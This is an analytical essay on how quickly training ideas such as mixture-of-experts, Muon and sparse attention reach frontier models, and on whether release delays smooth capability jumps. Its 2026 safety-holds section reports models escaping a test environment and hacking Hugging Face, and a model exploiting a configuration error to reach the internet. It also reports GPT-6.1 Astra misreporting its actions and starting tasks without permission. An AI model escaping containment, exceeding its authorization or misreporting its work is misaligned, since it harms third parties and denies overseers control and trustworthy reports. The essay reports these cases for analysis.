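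The model also poorly describes how researchers have chosen their run lengths. In a sample of 95 training runs, the average run used a chip that was about two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. If developers were timing their runs to get the best hardware, shorter runs should have had better chips than longer ones in the same year, but they did not consistently have them. New chip generations also arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. And the calculation treats chips as worthless after the run, when the company can keep using them.

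Some people who train open models through the research group EleutherAI said they do not plan around future progress because it is too hard to predict. A researcher at Epoch accepted that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year to hold if hardware and algorithms kept improving as fast as they had been.

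Both sides could be right, since a limit can hold even if nobody calculates it. None of the general language models in Epoch's table trained for longer than 180 days. Two game-playing systems, OpenAI Five (296 days) and DreamerV3 (272 days), trained for longer than 8.6 months. Falcon-180B's 180-day run exceeded the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months, which also accounted for growing budgets. But companies would dislike waiting a year for a model for many other reasons too, so the absence of very long runs is weak evidence for the limit.

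### From the end of training to release

OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer and better aligned after it finished training. Including the 95-day training run, at least nine months passed between the start of training and the release in March 2023. OpenAI also used post-training during this period to make the model follow instructions, so not all of the time was spent waiting.

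Elon Musk announced in early January 2025 that Grok 3's pretraining was complete, and xAI released the model on 17 February. Post-training, testing and preparation for release together took about six weeks, roughly a quarter of the time OpenAI took for GPT-4.

It can be hard to say when the wait begins. According to OpenAI, outside testers of its o1 series had access to versions from different stages of training between early August and mid-September 2024. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, on 12 September. When testers can start on an unfinished model, safety evaluation delays release by less than its full length, unless they find a problem that has to be fixed.

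Release can also be gradual. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September 2026, starting with enterprise customers who had access to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. The Next Web (2026) describes an earlier delay over the model's cyber capability. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported that paid ChatGPT plans and the API (the interface through which developers use OpenAI's models) would follow over the next few days. A few days add little to the total delay, but restrictions on what a model will do can last much longer, so the public may not get all of a model's abilities on its release date.

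### The safety holds of 2026

In 2026, safety problems interrupted training itself as well as release. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The main events at OpenAI after that were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 18 August | OpenAI has paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and is holding back its largest planned run |
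| 28 August | The largest planned run goes ahead |
| 3 September | Release of GPT-6 Astra begins |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| Late September | OpenAI decides not to release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Training resumes |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The first pause affected models that OpenAI intended to deploy. During the pause, the company strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and expanded its monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The hold on the largest planned run lasted longer because OpenAI wanted more evidence about the models' behaviour before going ahead. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. Continuing smaller runs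 while holding back the largest one resembles a scaling ladder applied to safety.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were part of a general tightening of standards as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. If so, some of the extra time may be permanent. OpenAI acknowledged in August that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

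In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. This time, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

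The two pauses total 25 days. OpenAI's accounts of them are mostly about reinforcement learning and other work in which models can act, for example by running code. A model has fewer chances to attack anything during ordinary pretraining. Safety incidents are therefore most likely to stop reinforcement learning, the stage that companies rely on for quick improvements.

OpenAI has proposed making such checks routine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on the framework. How much time the requirement would add depends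 on whether staff can prepare the documents while other work continues.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, because the model already worked when OpenAI decided not to release it. The company had planned an October release. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing multi-step tasks on its own, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. But it misreported its own actions more often than the previous version, and sometimes started tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

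GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1's planned release, depending on the intended date in October. The decision seems to have delayed customers' access to a better model by weeks rather than by a whole generation of models. OpenAI staff had a more capable model by September at the latest.

### New releases from an existing base model

OpenAI could recover this quickly partly because it didn't have to repeat pretraining. A post-training team can start from the same pretrained model as many times as it likes. A second attempt might use better tasks, a different way of rewarding success or more compute. This can produce a clearly better product with the same architecture and pretraining.

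InfoCity reports that OpenAI intended to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base for further reinforcement learning and for new models in the GPT-6 series. GPT-6.2 Astra may be one of these models, though OpenAI could also have had another base ready. OpenAI probably didn't pretrain a new base from scratch after shelving GPT-6.1, because a 90-day run that began on 28 September would have ended on 27 December, nearly six weeks after GPT-6.2 came out.

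The improvement was not trivial, at least by OpenAI's own measurements. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI released it in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API on the same day, without the staged start that GPT-6 Astra had.

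Developers can also work on several parts of post-training at once. For Beam, Reflection AI trained separate versions of the model for different purposes, including one for tasks such as programming and another for safety. It then combined them through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. In this case, the combined model made its own attempts at tasks, and the specialised versions acted as teachers, giving it feedback on its output. The company can therefore improve one teacher without waiting for new versions of all the others, though it still has to repeat the distillation.

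None of this helps someone with a new architecture, who needs a new pretraining run. A long series of quick releases from the same base model may even delay that run if the company is satisfied with how fast its products are improving.

### One laboratory's releases and the field's

The time between one laboratory's releases can vary widely. OpenAI released GPT-4 nearly three years after it published GPT-3, and GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. These intervals are not directly comparable, because the first included a new pretraining run with about 70 times as much compute and the second may have included no new pretraining.

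The delay depends on the time between runs that can use the idea. Suppose a laboratory starts a big pretraining run every nine months. An architecture change that becomes ready at a random time will wait an average of four and a half months for the next run, then three months for pretraining to finish. If release follows six weeks later, as it did for Grok 3, the idea reaches the public nine months after it was ready. If release takes another six months, as it did for GPT-4, the total is more than 13 months. These totals exclude the earlier tests on smaller models. The histories of particular ideas can help show how long those tests take.

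A post-training idea has a much shorter wait. If a new reinforcement-learning run started every 11 weeks, the idea would wait five or six weeks on average for the next one. A run as long as Beam's would take another four weeks, for a total of a little over two months before any further safety tests. The intervals in both examples are invented, but the difference between the examples should be typical because it comes mostly from how often each kind of run begins.

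The field moves faster than any single laboratory because laboratories release their models at different times. If five companies each put out a major model every ten months and spaced their releases evenly, a new one would appear every two months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model, gives an idea of the actual pace. The lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. In September 2026 the leader was GPT-6 Astra, with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

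The lead can change every seven weeks, about half the length of the largest pretraining runs in Epoch's table, because several laboratories are training at once and some new leaders reuse an existing base model. This interval doesn't measure how long a new idea takes to reach the frontier. An idea that just misses the start of one laboratory's pretraining run won't reach the frontier through a rival's release next month unless the rival already has the same idea.

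## How long have particular ideas taken to reach frontier models?

The six ideas below took between about seven months and almost five years to get from a first convincing result to a model near the frontier. For the quickest, scale-up experiments and the final training run probably account for most of that time. Other problems, such as poor software or the lack of a good enough starting model, delayed the slower ones for years.

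These figures depend on how the start and end are defined. Here, the start is the first public result in which the idea did well against a strong alternative. The end is when a developer released or described a general-purpose model that used the idea and could compete with the leading models of its day. Both definitions are debatable, and for mixture-of-experts models the choice of end date alone changes the figure by more than two years.

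### The transformer

The transformer was already at the frontier of machine translation in its first published test. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) introduced it as a translation system. For English to German, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. That was more than two points better than any earlier system, including ensembles of several models. It also set a record for English to French, after training for 3.5 days on eight GPUs.

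The transformer took another year to reach general language models, when OpenAI published its first GPT in June 2018. The model had 117 million parameters and learned from books before OpenAI adapted it to tasks such as answering questions. It beat the best published results on 9 of 12 tasks. Pretraining took about a month on eight GPUs, roughly nine times as long as the translation run. A laboratory could take a published idea almost directly to a leading model because the published experiments and the leading models were nearly the same size.

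Researchers probably spent most of the year working out a second idea, which was to pretrain a transformer on ordinary text and then adapt it. Scaling up came afterwards, with GPT-3, published in May 2020, using about 13,000 times as much compute as the larger translation model. The delay would be 35 months if measured to GPT-3, but by then the transformer had been the standard design for some time, and its advantage over the LSTM had been growing with compute.

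### Mixture-of-experts models

Noam Shazeer and other Google researchers published a convincing test of mixture-of-experts layers in January 2017, five months before the transformer paper. They placed these layers between LSTM layers and built models with up to 137 billion parameters. The models outperformed the best earlier systems at language modelling and translation, with less computation.

The next big step came more than three years later, in June 2020, when Google's GShard project put experts into a 600-billion-parameter transformer that translated 100 languages into English. Google's Switch Transformer followed in January 2021 with 1.6 trillion parameters. The Switch Transformer paper attributed the method's slow adoption to complexity, communication overhead and unstable training. Experts usually sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right chip and back.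 If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, some chips are overloaded while others wait. The Switch team simplified the routing by sending each token to one expert instead of several. They also made training more stable by starting from smaller parameter values and using higher numerical precision inside the router.

Google described GLaM, a mixture-of-experts language model with 1.2 trillion parameters, in December 2021, which gives a delay of 59 months. GLaM did better than GPT-3 on average across 29 tasks and took about a third of the energy to train, but it was a research model, not a public product. The delay would be 85 months if measured to February 2024, when Google confirmed that Gemini 1.5 Pro used a mixture-of-experts architecture. OpenAI may have used one earlier, in GPT-4 in March 2023, but the GPT-4 technical report gave no details of the architecture.

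Later refinements have been much quicker. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token. Researchers at Moonshot AI found in small experiments that adding more experts kept lowering the loss, even with the number of active parameters fixed. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), their report on a trillion-parameter model, using 8 of 384 experts reduces the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.5 by a factor of 1.15, compared with DeepSeek-V3's ratio. They used 384 experts in Kimi K2, which came out about seven months after DeepSeek-V3. The routing methods and software already existed, so the change mostly required choosing a different number of experts.

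### Muon

The Muon optimizer has the best public record of the six. Its first success was in a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to the contest's record table in *modded nanogpt*, Muon cut the best time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 on 4 October 2024. Even at full advertised speed, the chips could have done only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations in 24.9 minutes.

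The contest was an inexpensive way to avoid the problem of badly tuned AdamW baselines, because anyone who could tune AdamW well enough could take the record back from Muon. The blogger varunneal quotes Keller Jordan, Muon's main developer, as saying "I only trust speedruns." Jordan claims in *Muon optimizer* that Muon learns over 30% more efficiently from each training example and adds less than 3% to the running time.

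Small models could not settle whether this would last. Jordan and others soon tried Muon on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but nobody had yet used it for a model trained on trillions of tokens. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, took it further at Moonshot AI and ran into three problems:

- **Shrinking gains.** Muon's advantage faded as models grew and trained on more data. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, plain Muon learned faster at first, but some parameters then grew too large. Adding weight decay fixed this.
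- **Uneven changes.** Muon made smaller changes to some parameter matrices than to others, depending on their shape. If one matrix's longer side was four times as long as another's, its typical change was half as large. The team rescaled the changes to cancel this out and to match the usual size of AdamW's, so that they could reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay.
- **Unsuitable software.** Muon needs a whole matrix to calculate its changes, but the usual software splits the optimizer's work among many chips. The team wrote a version that gathers the pieces first, at the cost of up to 25% more communication.

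They then compared the two optimizers on five models, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon needed about 52% as much compute to match AdamW, a compute-efficiency gain of about 1.9. The fitted exponents were −0.052 for Muon and −0.054 for AdamW. By the formula for comparing two scaling laws, this difference would shrink the gain by about 8% with each tenfold increase in compute, to around 1.4 at Kimi K2's size. But the exponents are so close that the decline could easily be noise.

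The next step up in scale was Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, which Moonshot AI trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. The team also trained an otherwise identical model with AdamW for the first 1.2 trillion tokens. At that point, Moonlight was well ahead on the programming benchmark HumanEval (37.2% against 29.3%), about level on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (60.4% against 60.2%), and behind on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (43.2% against 45.3%).

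There was still doubt about the software. In April 2025, *Dion* (2025), a paper on an alternative to Muon, considered a run like the one for Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest language model of 2024. In theory, Muon would add about 0.5% to the arithmetic. But existing software made many chips repeat the same calculations, and according to the paper, these would be a bottleneck even if communication between chips took no time. Kimi K2, released three months later, didn't quite refute this, because its expert matrices are much smaller than Llama's matrices, so Muon's extra work requires less computation.

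Moonshot AI also found a problem that had not appeared in its smaller tests. When it trained a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, attention scores quickly passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. A common remedy would not work with the memory-saving form of attention planned for Kimi K2, so the team wrote its own, QK-Clip, which shrinks the parameters that produce a set of attention scores whenever the largest score exceeds a limit. With a limit of 100, Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in loss. The largest scores stayed at the limit for roughly the first 30% of training and then fell without further adjustment.

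NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 instruct* gives Kimi K2's release date on Hugging Face as 12 July 2025, which was 281 days after Muon's first contest record. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, Kimi K2's pretraining took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least 250,000 times as much as the record run. On 17 July, Kimi K2 ranked fifth on LMSYS Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and first among open models. That put it near the frontier in ability, though it used only about a hundredth of Grok 3's compute.

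Moonshot AI did not train a second Kimi K2 with AdamW, so the model's success doesn't prove that Muon still saved compute at that scale. One of the largest direct comparisons came a year later, when *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested both optimizers on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW throughout, and its lead grew when the models processed more text before each weight update. These runs used up to 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixtieth of the compute used to pretrain Kimi K2. The results suggest that Moonshot AI was right to use Muon, though it had weaker evidence when it made that choice.

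### DeepSeek's sparse attention

In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. OpenAI published a version with fixed patterns in April 2019 and used something similar in some of GPT-3's layers 13 months later. DeepSeek's newer version chooses tokens by their content, which is more flexible but harder to run quickly on existing chips.

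DeepSeek described its first version, Native Sparse Attention, in February 2025 and used it to train a 27-billion-parameter model on about 260 billion tokens. On average, this model did at least as well as one with full attention, and it generated text up to 11.6 times as fast when the input was 64,000 tokens long. DeepSeek designed the method around how GPUs read memory, because a method that skips most of the arithmetic can still be slow if it reads scattered pieces of data.

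The version that reached users was simpler. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, has a small component called an indexer, which scores the earlier tokens and selects 2,048 of them for full attention. DeepSeek started from a finished model with ordinary attention instead of pretraining a new one, and first trained the indexer to match that model's attention. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 944 billion tokens, equal to about 6% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

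This architecture change took only about seven months, partly because it didn't have to wait for a new pretraining run, as such changes usually do. DeepSeek also kept the later training as similar as possible to the earlier model's, which allowed a fair comparison at full size. The two models did about equally well on benchmarks, but the new one cost less to run on long texts.

The method kept changing afterwards. *DeepSeek-V4* (June 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that compresses its stored information about earlier tokens before selecting from it. At a context length of a million tokens, the model needs 27% as much computation for each new token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10% as much memory for stored information, although it has more active parameters.

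### Reinforcement learning on chains of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In March 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google introduced STaR, an early method for improving it. They had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning for a set of questions, then trained it on the reasoning that had led to correct answers. On a test of common-sense questions, it did about as well as a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly. STaR is a very simple method related to the reinforcement learning that laboratories use today.

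In February 2024, DeepSeek published a more direct test on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model attempted each math problem several times, and training made it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average. Its score on a set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful gain that gave little sign that a new kind of model was about to appear.

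OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, 29 months after the STaR paper. It reported that the full o1 solved 74% of the problems on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its ordinary model, GPT-4o. The 29 months are the gap between one group's paper and another group's product. OpenAI has not published a dated history of the smaller experiments behind o1, so the time from its own first success to o1 could have been much shorter.

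More is known about the work behind DeepSeek's next attempt, DeepSeek-R1, which it released on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. The base model was DeepSeek-V3, released less than four weeks earlier. In a first version called R1-Zero, reinforcement learning raised the score on the same competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later said this run took about 198 hours on 512 chips. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so to make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and rewarded it for keeping to one language.

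The strength of the base model seems to have mattered a lot. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the competition when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was trained on R1's answers instead.

Later models could use the idea almost immediately. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, about three months after o1-preview. DeepSeek used the idea in building DeepSeek-V4 to train specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined them by distillation, much as Reflection AI did for Beam.

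### A new connection between layers

DeepSeek-V4 also provides a good 2026 example of the kind of idea the imaginary researcher had in the opening section. A transformer normally passes information from layer to layer through a single main stream, to which each layer adds its output. In September 2024, researchers at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections, which replace this stream with several parallel ones and let the model learn how to mix them. They tested the method on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and one of these models learned about 1.8 times as fast with it.

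When DeepSeek tried hyper-connections on a model with 27 billion parameters, the loss suddenly jumped partway through training. Repeated mixing could amplify signals by a factor of about 3,000. DeepSeek fixed this by restricting the mixing so that it averages the streams and cannot keep amplifying them. It published this version, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, on 31 December 2025, with tests at 3 billion, 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. The new method added 6.7% to training time.

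By 19 June 2026, the method was in DeepSeek-V4, at most 21 months after the original proposal and less than six months after DeepSeek's own paper. DeepSeek probably chose the method, and perhaps started the training run, before it published that paper. Otherwise, it would have had to pretrain a model with 49 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens, post-train it and write the report in less than six months.

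DeepSeek says its strongest version of V4 is about three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning. A stricter definition of the frontier would exclude it, along with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

### What filled the time?

| Idea | First convincing result | Tests and fixes on the way | First use near the frontier | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | January 2017, LSTMs with up to 137 billion parameters | Transformers with 600 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters; simpler routing and steadier training | GLaM, December 2021 | 59 months |
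| Transformer | June 2017, translation model trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs | No ladder on record; OpenAI added pretraining on ordinary text | GPT, June 2018 | 12 months |
| Reinforcement learning on chains of thought | March 2022, 6 billion parameters | 7-billion-parameter mathematics model; OpenAI's own tests are unpublished | o1-preview, September 2024 | 29 months |
| Hyper-connections | September 2024, up to 7 billion parameters | 3 billion to 27 billion parameters; limits on mixing | DeepSeek-V4, by June 2026 | At most 21 months |
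| Muon | October 2024, 124 million parameters | 399 million to 53 billion parameters; weight decay, rescaled changes, QK-Clip and new software | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 months |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | February 2025, 27 billion parameters | Simpler selection of tokens; added to a finished model | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | 7 months |

Staged testing causes only two parts of these intervals, the scale-up experiments and the wait for the next run. Missing hardware or software and doubt about an idea would have delayed it even if laboratories put every promising method straight into their largest model.

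Nearly all of Muon's nine months could count as time spent scaling up, since tests at various sizes ran for most of that period, alongside the software work. The roughly five months between Moonlight and Kimi K2 had to include the 53-billion-parameter test, the fix, the main pretraining run and post-training, which left little idle time. If Moonshot AI had skipped the 53-billion-parameter test, it would probably have discovered the exploding attention scores in the trillion-parameter model instead, so the test may have saved more time than it took.

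Most of the seven months that sparse attention took could count too, although DeepSeek spent some of them redesigning the method. DeepSeek hardly had to wait for a training run because it could start from a finished model.

Of the 59 months in the history of mixture-of-experts models, at most 18, from GShard to GLaM, look like a sequence of larger and larger tests. During the three and a half years before that, researchers lacked convenient software and a reliable way to keep training stable, and they had to move the method from LSTMs to transformers. Better forecasts from small models would have done little to solve most of these problems.

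The only recorded scale-up time for the transformer is GPT's month of training. For reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the share of the delay that OpenAI spent on scale-up is unknown, but DeepSeek's runs took days once it had a strong base model. Much of the time between STaR and o1 was probably spent building better base models and finding out that the method was worth a large run. Hyper-connections are a mixed case, because the instability appeared during scale-up, but DeepSeek then needed a new mathematical idea to remove it.

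These divisions are rough. None of the records gives the date when a developer approved the idea for its main model, and few give the date when the main run began, so a few months of waiting could easily be mistaken for a few months of testing. Waiting and testing also overlap when a team keeps testing an idea because the next run isn't ready.

### Have the delays become shorter?

Delays appear to have shortened. The two ideas from 2017 took 12 and 59 months to reach frontier models, while the more recent Muon and DeepSeek's sparse attention took nine and seven. But a sample like this would show a decline even if nothing had changed, because it can include a recent idea only if that idea reached the frontier quickly. An idea first published in October 2024 that took 59 months, as mixture-of-experts models did, would not reach the frontier until September 2029.

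Suppose that delays have always been equally likely to last 6, 12, 24 or 60 months. By late 2026, all the ideas from 2017 would have reached frontier models, with an average delay of 25.5 months. Of the ideas from February 2025, only those with delays of 6 or 12 months would have arrived, with an average delay of 9 months. Someone comparing the two averages would wrongly conclude that ideas were reaching frontier models nearly three times as fast as before.

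The recent cases also come from only two companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which publish far more about their methods than the leading American laboratories. Their largest runs use less compute, so they don't have to scale an idea up as far. Closed laboratories might be slower because their runs are larger and more expensive, or faster because they can run more tests at once.

Secrecy distorts the measured delay in both directions. If a laboratory uses an idea for a year before anyone publishes it, the measured delay will be too short and may even be negative. If the laboratory keeps a finished model private for months, the measured delay will be too long, because it includes months after the idea had already improved the laboratory's best model.

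This section covers only ideas that worked, so its six examples don't show how many promising methods fail in larger experiments, or how long laboratories spend on those methods first. The DeepSeek-R1 paper is unusual in describing two other approaches to reasoning that the team tried and abandoned. One scored each step of the model's reasoning, and the other searched through many possible next steps.

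A fairer study would choose ideas when they first appeared and follow all of them, including those that never reached a large model. It could start with optimizers. Wen and colleagues tested ten alternatives to AdamW in 2025, and a researcher could record when each one first appeared, the largest model anyone has trained with it, and whether a frontier model has used it. If the study followed enough ideas and counted those not yet adopted as evidence too, it could show whether the delay had really changed.

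## Does the delay smooth a large discovery or only postpone it?

A delay that is the same for every idea postpones a jump without making it smaller. Suppose every idea takes exactly nine months to get from its first successful test to a released model. A laboratory makes a small discovery most months, and one month it makes a huge one. Nine months later, its customers get a huge improvement all at once.

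If A(t) is the quality of the best methods known at time t, and D is the delay, then models released at time t use methods of quality A(t − D). This is the same curve shifted to the right by D, with jumps just as large and a slope just as steep.

A long delay is therefore compatible with fast progress. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a nine-month delay means that the best known methods are always about 2.3 times as efficient as those in released models. With an 18-month delay, they would be about 5.2 times as efficient. In both cases, released models would use methods three times as efficient as those used in models released a year earlier.

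The delay does reduce the rate of progress if each model helps to develop the next. Suppose each generation triples efficiency, and work on a new generation can't start until the previous one is ready to help. A twelve-month cycle would triple efficiency each year, and a six-month cycle would multiply it by nine. A laboratory can use its own models before releasing them, so only the time until internal use counts.

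To make a large discovery arrive gradually, something has to deliver part of its benefit before the rest.

### When can a test model beat the frontier?

Models from the upper rungs of a scaling ladder could smooth the effect of a large discovery if they were good enough. As a simplification, suppose a new method multiplies compute efficiency by G, and a test model uses a fraction f of the compute used for the best existing model. The test model is then as good as an old-method model trained with fG times the best existing model's compute, so it beats the best existing model only if fG is greater than 1.

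The table gives fG for three invented ideas:

| Share of frontier compute (f) | 3× idea | 10× idea | 1,000× idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1/10 | 0.3 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |

A 10× idea tested at a tenth of full scale only matches the old frontier, so its whole gain arrives with the full run. A 1,000× idea exceeds the old frontier by 10× at a hundredth of full scale, by 100× at a tenth, and by 1,000× in the full run, so its gain arrives in three tenfold steps. This assumes that the gain is the same at every scale and that the laboratory turns its test models into finished products.

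If each rung uses s times as much compute as the one below, the largest step is the smaller of G and s. Staged testing can therefore break up only very large discoveries. The top rung of Beam's ladder used about a fifteenth of the final run's compute, so an idea would need a gain of more than 15 before any test model could beat a full-sized model trained the old way. Muon's gain was about 1.9 in Moonshot AI's tests, and even the mixture-of-experts design, with a measured gain of 7, would have fallen well short.

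A fifteenfold step would also be abrupt. Grok 3 came nearly two years after GPT-4 and used about 17 times as much training compute.

The steps are larger still for a method whose gain grows with scale. Suppose a method is worth a factor of 100 in compute at full scale, and this gain grows by a factor of 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. At a tenth of full scale, the method is worth a factor of about 42, so the test model is equivalent to one trained with 4.2 times the old frontier's compute. The full run uses ten times as much compute as the test but brings a 24-fold step in equivalent compute.

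Intermediate models can also come too close together to help anyone adapt. If the full run takes 90 days, the same chips could in principle finish a run a tenth as large in nine days and one a hundredth as large in under a day. Done from smallest to largest, the three runs would bring the 1,000× idea to ten times the old frontier on the first day, 100 times on about the tenth, and 1,000 times on about the hundredth. In practice, small runs use a whole cluster less efficiently, and post-training could add weeks to each step. But a laboratory in a hurry could still complete the steps much faster than outsiders could respond.

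Commenters on Filan's post about his conversation with Shah discussed how much time people would need to understand an AI failure. One imagined an AI cashier that gave free food to customers who told it a sad story, losing the company millions of dollars before people worked out why a few months later. Another worried that several months was too long, even if AI was improving fairly slowly. The first replied that the cashier was a weak system from a time when a few months would not yet make much difference, though they might later, when systems improved faster.

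### What several laboratories change

Staggered releases smooth ordinary progress very well. Suppose one laboratory improves steadily by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and releases a model every ten months. Each release raises the record by almost 12 points. If five equally good laboratories do the same and space their releases evenly, the record rises by about 2.3 points every two months. The actual record has risen in much the same way since GPT-4, with a median step of about 2 points.

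This does less to smooth a single large discovery, because the frontier is the best model available rather than the average one. If the leading laboratory is the first to use an idea worth 10 points, the frontier rises by 10 points at once. If a laboratory 3 points behind uses it first, the frontier rises by 7 points, and then by another 3 when the leader adopts it. A trailing laboratory makes the jump smaller only if it is close behind the leader and gets the idea into a product sooner.

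Filan and Shah disagreed about how close competing laboratories would be in capability. Filan expected a series of groups, each only slightly less capable than the one ahead. Shah expected large gaps, because groups have unequal resources and don't share everything they know. He argued that gradual improvement over time doesn't imply small differences between groups at any one time. If he is right, the leader's jumps will largely determine how smoothly the frontier advances.

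The index only partly supports Filan's expectation. The leading model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. In eight of those changes, OpenAI replaced one of its own models, so competition between companies accounts for only about half of them.

Delays can also smooth a discovery if its parts take different amounts of time to reach customers. Suppose an idea worth 10 points has four equal parts, which take three, six, nine and twelve months. The jump becomes four steps of 2.5 points. DeepSeek's sparse attention arrived a little like this, first in a simple version and later in a more elaborate one.

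### How bundling turns small ideas into a jump

Waiting for the next training run can have the opposite effect. Suppose researchers find ten independent ideas over a year, each with a compute-efficiency gain of 1.2. If the laboratory could add each one to its best model immediately, progress would come in ten steps of 20%. If it holds all ten for one big run, the new model has a gain of:

1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

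Customers get a 6.2× step even though no single idea was worth 6.2×. No test model would have given them part of that gain early, because a test model at a fifteenth of full scale would be equivalent to one trained with only 0.41 times the old frontier's compute.

The real step would probably be smaller, because ideas that work separately often work badly together. If only five of the ten still worked when combined, the step would be about 2.5. But a new pretraining run often uses much more compute than the last one, which makes the step larger.

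A jump in a chart of released models is therefore weak evidence that a single idea produced a large gain. A year of small improvements could equally cause it. More frequent training runs would make these jumps smaller, as would adding improvements to an existing model through post-training.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on abrupt changes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a broader case for gradual progress in a written debate with Yudkowsky in late 2021 and in the comments that followed. He argued that when a technology is obviously valuable, many people try many different ways to build it. He said that in fields with heavy spending, most progress is gradual by most measures, and he saw no good argument that AI would be an exception.

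He also claimed that better approaches usually start out worse than the ones they replace. In a small field, nobody may notice a new approach until it overtakes the old one, but people in a large field usually invest heavily in it well before then. Suppose the existing approach scores 150 on some index and gains 14 points a year, while a new one scores 130 and gains 30. The new approach catches up after 15 months. The best score then rises more than twice as fast as before, but it never jumps, and anyone tracking both approaches has more than a year's warning.

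Christiano guessed that about 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps. He still gave about a 30% chance that the world economy would double in a single year without first doubling over four years, and perhaps a 10–20% chance of the more extreme kind of change that Yudkowsky imagined.

Yudkowsky offered as a counterexample EfficientZero, a 2021 AI system that learned to play Atari video games from only about two hours of play. Its average score was 2.7 times the previous best. He thought a ratio of scores was a poor measure of the size of the advance and asked how much more play the older method would need to catch up, which is the same kind of comparison as a compute-efficiency gain. One estimate was that it would need about four times as much.

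Christiano did not find this very surprising. By his rough estimate, the same measure had improved fourfold and then twofold in the previous two years, and few people had been working on it. He would have been much more surprised if the result had proved crucial for something economically important, such as robotics.

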